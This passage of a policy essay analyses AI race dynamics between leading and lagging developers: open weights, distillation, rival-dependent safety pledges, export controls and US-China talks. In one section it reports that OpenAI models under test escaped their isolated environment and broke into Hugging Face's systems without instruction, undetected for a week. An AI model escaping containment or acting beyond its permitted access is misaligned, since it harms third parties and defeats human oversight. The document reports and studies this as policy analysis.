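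Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not in the safety index. In November 2025, CAISI judged its Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, though behind the leading American models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI then tested the hacking skills of its successor, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never prevented it from attempting the attack.

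The agencies published this on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model. Moonshot then released the model's parameters for anyone to download, along with a technical report, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. It had planned the release before the tests.

### Giving the model away

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a faulty model when people use it through the developer's own service, but not when they run downloaded copies themselves. Users can also remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so even good safeguards only stop people who don't remove them.

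Laggards have a commercial reason to give their models away. Suppose wider use of its technology is worth 20 to any developer, but giving a model away would cost it 60 per cent of its income from paid access. A leader earning 100 would lose 60 and gain 20, so it would keep its model closed, while a laggard earning 10 would lose only 6 for the same gain, so it would publish. Even if both cared equally about safety, the laggard would give up control of its model because it has less income to lose. The increase in use can be large. Downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025.

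How dangerous this is depends on how far the laggards trail. CAISI estimated in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. With a gap that long, a dangerous ability would usually appear first in a closed model, giving defenders several months to prepare before anyone could download a model that had it. That time shrinks if the laggards catch up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

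Open weights also have safety benefits. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on its own servers without asking permission, and outside researchers can study open-weight models far more closely than closed ones. A leader can also release open weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025. But gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's best closed models, so OpenAI gave away much less than a laggard does when it publishes its best model.

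### Copying ability without safeguards

A lagging developer can also catch up through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It warned that models built this way were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. That July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to The Decoder.

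Anthropic's warning makes technical sense. Some of a leading model's protection comes from separate programs that check its inputs and outputs, and a rival cannot copy those programs by collecting the model's answers. A rival that asks the model mainly about mathematics and programming will also collect few refusals to train on. Researchers led by Xiangyu Qi found in 2023 that further training on harmless material could weaken a model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests.

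But distillation can also copy refusals. In 2023, hobbyists who trained small models on ChatGPT's answers found that the models had learned to refuse, and those who wanted "uncensored" versions had to delete the refusals from the data first. Whether safeguards survive distillation depends on which questions the developer asks the original model and how it filters the answers.

The government tests can't show whether distillation caused these weaknesses. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness in hacking supports the accusation of distillation, presumably because American developers block many such answers, leaving little to copy. But Moonshot might equally have put less effort into that skill. DeepSeek's weak safeguards could come from distillation or from a decision not to spend much on safety training. To tell which, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the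 copied answers, give both versions the same safety training and then attack them. The existing evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a laggard can copy ability quickly but still has to do much of the safety work itself.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have written competition into their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version it adopted in April 2025, allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability, its two danger levels, without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, and it may make the change only if it

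- judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announces the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and shares information to prove it.

This exception applies whether OpenAI is ahead or behind. It would mainly let the least careful developer determine how weak OpenAI's safeguards could be. If a laggard published an open-weight model at the High level, the model's safeguards would offer almost no protection, and almost any safeguards OpenAI used would be stronger. The requirement not to increase overall risk is therefore the only one that would restrain OpenAI much, and OpenAI judges its own compliance with it. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, a reckless laggard could do much of its harm by changing what the leader does.

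Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July makes most of its promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing. These promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

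| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no rival will soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models, or about to have them, have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
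| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| It has no significant lead, and a rival lacks strong safety measures | No specific promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic revised its safety commitments, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Someone who had pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others didn't make similar ones. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation.

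Anthropic's policy is the clearest written evidence that a developer's caution may depend on its position, because the company promises to delay a highly capable model only while it has a lead. But the promise would end whether Anthropic was far behind its rivals or nearly level with them. A company far behind wouldn't have a highly capable model to delay, so the lack of a promise matters most for companies that are nearly level, which supports the rival claim about close races.

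Google DeepMind wrote in an earlier version of its framework that its adoption of the rules "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In April it published a new version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the new version better overall, but finds that it still relies on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. The safety index's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its earlier commitments to pause, and that Meta had weakened its own.

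Three of the four companies that the reviewers criticised for weakening such pledges were the leaders. Laggards such as DeepSeek and Mistral had made no comparable pledges to weaken, which is worse for safety but less visible. The leaders have said they would support slowing down if their competitors did so at the same time and outsiders could verify it, so at least in public they describe the problem as one of coordination.

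### Shorter tests at the front

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024, according to the Washington Post, it compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date the day before a Google event. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine a new model, and that people familiar with the process attributed this to competition. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o, and said in 2025 that automated tests had made its work more efficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the 2025 reports came out shortly before the company announced new, more flexible rules.

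OpenAI was at or near the top throughout this period. No other developer had a model close to GPT-4 when OpenAI was testing it, but by spring 2025 Google had caught up. The timing fits the claim about close races better than the claim about laggards. It isn't proof, because OpenAI was also releasing models much more often, and a small update may need less testing than a new generation.

The most serious known lapse of 2026 also happened at a leading company. That summer, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online, though nobody had told them to. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week later. The Next Web's *OpenAI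 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

A laggard could hardly have caused this accident, because its models wouldn't have been good enough at hacking. Fudenberg and Koh model this danger, in which the most capable system advances beyond what anyone knows about safety. Counting skipped tests can also mislead, since this accident happened during a safety test.

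*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in OpenAI's training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after meeting its new requirements, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic was level or close behind at the time, so OpenAI accepted some risk of losing ground by slowing down, although it did so only after an embarrassing accident.

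In the same months, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but the company told Constantin that the team still existed (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company is rewriting the whole Preparedness Framework, so the framework's exception for careless rivals may change.

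### Money, law and customers

Trailing developers may test less because they can't afford more. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. If a full programme of safety tests cost $20 million a year, it would take 19 per cent of Z.ai's revenue but only 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion. Chinese developers also have less computing power to spare for monitoring, because American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips. Lack of money can't explain limited testing at xAI, though, which raised $20 billion in January 2026.

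A weaker model may also need fewer tests, since an older, equally capable model has already shown what models at that level can do. This justification has become less convincing because OpenAI was already treating its GPT-5 models as potentially dangerous in biology in 2025, and by mid-2026 GLM-5.2 matched one of them in overall capability and answered sensitive biology questions more often.

The pattern of published safety frameworks matches national law better than it matches companies' rank in AI. All five American-owned companies in the safety index have published one, including Meta and xAI, and none of the other four has. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. However, several companies published frameworks before any law required them, and Mistral, which is subject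 to European law, has not yet published one. Chinese regulators have concentrated on political content, and developers have responded. DeepSeek can evidently shape its models' behaviour when the state insists on it, since CAISI found that its models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did.

Some developers far behind the leaders have adopted safety policies without a scandal to prompt them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, including Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. These three sell largely to businesses and governments, which may ask for such assurances before they buy. Publishing a policy is easy for a company that may never build a model dangerous enough to trigger it, so these policies are weak evidence of how the companies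 would act if they were catching up fast.

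## Sharing safety technology, closing the gap or widening it

A leader worried about a reckless rival can offer it safer technology, narrow or widen its own lead, or try to make second place easier to accept. Any of these can reduce the danger in one situation and increase it in another.

### American help with nuclear safety

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four American attempts to share nuclear safety and security technology. The technologies included permissive action links, the coded locks that Kennedy ordered for NATO's weapons in 1962.

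| Country and period | What the United States shared | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The idea of coded locks and the reasons for using them | Working designs |
| China, 1990–99 | Contacts between weapons laboratories, mainly on guarding nuclear material | The locks |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Long-running joint work on the safety and storage of warheads | Classified details of its own warheads |
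| Pakistan, 2001–05 | Equipment and training for guarding nuclear sites | The locks |

Ding's explanation is that simple technologies are easier to share than complex ones. The first locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers mainly needed to know that such a device existed and was worth having. In December 1962 the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described American safeguards in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about them. Soviet engineers later built their own locks, though they might have done so anyway.

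Later safety devices were built deep into the warhead, so an engineer could hardly explain them without revealing how the warhead worked. Sharing them takes long cooperation between scientists who trust each other. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, and a 1994 agreement let them exchange unclassified information about warhead safety. Chinese and American scientists had started similar contacts, which ended in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons secrets.

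The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal, on items such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. The administration decided against sharing the locks, although many American experts considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Some officials feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons, a worry that had also stopped the Clinton administration from giving the locks to China. Pakistani officials, for their part, suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

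*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats the sharing of nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union as a precedent for AI. No government gains if a rival loses control of a superhuman system, so each has a reason to publish whatever it learns about preventing that. If Ding is right, sharing will work best for ideas that fit in a research paper, such as a way to test a model for dangerous abilities. Helping a rival build a monitoring system for its best model would require the kind of trust that American and Chinese weapons scientists lost in 1999.

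*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation could also advance a rival's AI more than one's own, or expose national secrets. For example, researchers estimating how much damage AI hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure might need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

### When safety help backfires

The owner of a safer weapon may use it more freely. Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to Europe until his officials could secure them. The build-up resumed once they had a plan for locks, and by 1971 the United States had about 7,300 nuclear weapons there. The number would probably have grown anyway because NATO feared the Soviet army, but the locks removed one objection. If Pakistan had received American locks, its generals might similarly have felt safer moving weapons towards the front.

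Judging by the race model of Stafford and colleagues, sharing safety technology still helps when the laggard would deploy anyway. In the earlier example of risk compensation, better safety knowledge cut a laggard's risk of disaster from 11 to 8 per cent and raised its chance of winning from 3 to 6 per cent. That was enough to make a laggard with an enmity of 0.6 deploy instead of waiting, so the danger rose from zero to 8 per cent. A laggard with an enmity of 0.9 would have deployed anyway, so the same help would lower the danger from 11 to 8 per cent. Sharing is therefore most useful with bitter enemies, the countries that governments least want to help.

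Gan finds a milder version of the effect among identical AI developers. In the model's illustrative scenario, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if nobody changed speed. But the developers respond by racing faster, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent.

### Moving the laggard forwards or backwards

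Stafford and colleagues compare rivals in a technology race to runners near the finish. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind accept that they have lost. A runner slightly behind the leading group can still win, but only by cutting a corner.

With an enmity of 0.9, the laggard in the earlier example accepts an 11 per cent chance of disaster for a 3 per cent chance of winning. A leader could deter it by cutting its chance of winning to 1 per cent. Disaster would then end 11 of every 12 decisive attempts, or about 92 per cent, and this laggard gambles only if that share is below 90 per cent. Alternatively, the leader could let the laggard catch up. The laggard would then understand the technology well enough to use the safer version, with which disaster ends only 1 in 14 decisive attempts.

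Restricting a lagging country's technology and helping it catch up can both backfire if the policy stops halfway. Restrictions may leave a country that was nearly level with the leader just far enough behind to want to gamble on riskier automation. If a country is far behind, help may make its technology just good enough for that gamble to work. And if the two sides are only moderate enemies, the laggard wasn't going to gamble anyway, so helping it catch up creates an unnecessary close race.

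A leader could also offer help in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries that give up nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology. When being first is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. One plausible reason is that a laggard close behind would give up too much by stopping, while a leader far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries in return for a promise.

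The most extreme way to close a gap that Gan considers is for every developer to publish its capability findings at once. None could then get ahead, and in the model all would slow to the pace they would choose together. Real developers publish late and keep a lot to themselves. Publishing would also give their findings to foreign rivals, so no government trying to stay ahead is likely to require it.

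### Controls on chip exports

The United States has been trying to widen its lead over China since October 2022, when it restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips. A year later it tightened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the original limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of those chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for the company than money.

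Policy has gone back and forth since then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that Washington repeatedly loosened the controls, for instance by allowing some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip. But in November 2026, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* listed new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on relations with China.

It is hard to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers, because nobody knows how large the gap with American developers would have been without them. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In American government tests in 2026, Z.ai's best model was about six months behind and DeepSeek's about eight. The controls may have kept Chinese developers from catching up, but they have not left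 them far behind. Chinese developers could also train on the answers of American models, which chip controls do little to prevent. The controls gave Beijing another reason to fund its own chips.

There is no good evidence that the controls made Chinese developers more or less careful. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Z.ai still had not published one by summer 2026, but neither had Mistral, which made the same promise and can buy the chips that Chinese companies can't. A shortage of chips therefore can't be the whole explanation. It could still reduce the computing power that developers spend on safety tests, but outsiders would need to see companies' budgets to find out.

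A lag of six to eight months might be the dangerous distance in Stafford and colleagues' model if a country could gain a decisive advantage with slightly inferior AI. Such an advantage is hard to imagine from a chatbot but easier to imagine from a tool that breaks into military networks. The controls may also increase hostility, which in the model can raise the chance of disaster but never lower it. A policy that reduces a laggard's chance of winning can therefore also make it more willing to take risks.

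### Would a large lead invite an attack?

A large lead appeals to people who worry about safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead over China and then give up part of it for safety if necessary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this assumes American leaders would choose to do so, and that China would not attack before they finished.

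In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would intervene if it saw a rival about to achieve dominance through AI. It could spy on the project, secretly sabotage it, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought it could keep the peace, because no state would try to gain a dominant lead if it expected its rivals to wreck the attempt.

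Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Governments can't measure a rival's progress in AI as easily as they can count its missiles and aircraft, so they may not know when to act. A developer that keeps copies of its software elsewhere might also recover quickly from an attack on one data centre.

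Whether a laggard gains from sabotaging the leader depends largely on the risk of war. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose the race without sabotage, defeat would mean a loss of 100, and sabotage has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the leader. Sabotage then cuts its expected loss from the race to 60. If war would mean a loss of 1,000, a 5 per cent chance of provoking one adds an expected loss of 50, for a total of 110, and the laggard does better to accept defeat. If the chance of war is only 2 per cent, the total is 80 and sabotage is the better choice.

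China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a war started by either to stop research that looks harmless as hard to imagine. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, which makes an attack less likely. But the paper notes that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that many advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims.

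Fear of a rival's growing lead could push a government towards riskier automation, though an attack on data centres would not itself be an example. The government might worry that the leader's AI would soon find its submarines or stop its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even very advanced systems of this kind, but a government that disagreed might still prepare its forces to launch faster. This is the second-strike argument again, and here a wider lead makes it stronger.

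### Rules for incidents with uncrewed weapons

Some agreements are meant to reduce the danger without changing who is ahead. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after years of collisions and near misses between their navies. It required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

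Horowitz and Scharre have proposed an agreement on autonomous weapons that would set out how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near foreign forces and how those forces should treat them. They also suggested marking such craft and keeping them out of certain areas. One such encounter occurred in December 2016, when a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later after a diplomatic protest. If an armed machine made a dangerous manoeuvre, the two governments might not know whether it had been ordered or resulted from a software fault.

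A lagging state could join an agreement like this without revealing its software or giving up a weapon, and it would gain some protection against a misunderstanding that its cruder systems might cause. But nobody can verify from the outside how a drone will react, and a state that harasses its neighbours could falsely blame a malfunction.

The United States and China have not agreed on such rules, but in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel helps only if both sides answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

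### Liability and common rules for firms

Companies can be sued, which gives governments a tool they don't have against other states. In the earlier example, a laggard with a prize of 100 and a loss of 50 gambled because it ignored the equal loss that fell on others. If courts made it pay for that loss too, its expected loss would rise from 17.5 to 35, which is more than its expected prize of 30, so it would hold back.

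Liability deters a laggard only if it can pay. If it went bankrupt after paying out 10 of the 25 it owed to others, its expected loss would be 24.5 and it would still gamble. Unless the law also requires insurance, liability restrains a rich laggard like Boeing or Meta better than a struggling start-up. No payment could make up for a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war.

Courts may also punish the wrong person. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

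A company can obey a common rule without falling behind. In Gan's scenario, three developers each put half their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one cuts its share to 5 per cent, the others cut theirs only to 44 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 65 per cent. If all three cut their share to 5 per cent, it falls to 40 per cent.

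The closest thing American developers have to a common rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and have an internal team check those controls, with further oversight from an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects that it won't slow the race.

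The developers in Gan's model are identical, so it can't show whether a trailing company would be more likely to break such a promise. The accord does matter for laggards in one way, because Meta and xAI accepted the same outside audits as the leaders. A real audit would be a big change for xAI, which has a weak record on risk assessment. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese company signed, so four of the five lowest-scoring developers in the AI Safety Index have promised nothing under the accord.

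Rules might also weaken the habit of copying a careless rival. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude from their experiment that governments should reduce the reward for answering one unsafe move with another and make sure that a careful developer can still compete. Their data better support the first recommendation, because players responded more clearly to the rival's last move than to their own position.

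### American and Chinese talks in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials also valued the talks as a chance to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. If both sides learned how large the gap is, the race would probably become safer, unless a small lead were enough to decide it.

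During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with the channel for incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using a term Trump prefers, while the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

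Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to address the security risks of AI together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. Xi may have been sincere, but rules that slow everyone down also suit China because it is trying to catch up with the United States. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two sides left their dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

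The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That goes well beyond the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons. But American policy still permits weapons with no human in the loop, which is consistent with the agreement only if a commander's decision to launch such a weapon counts as human involvement.
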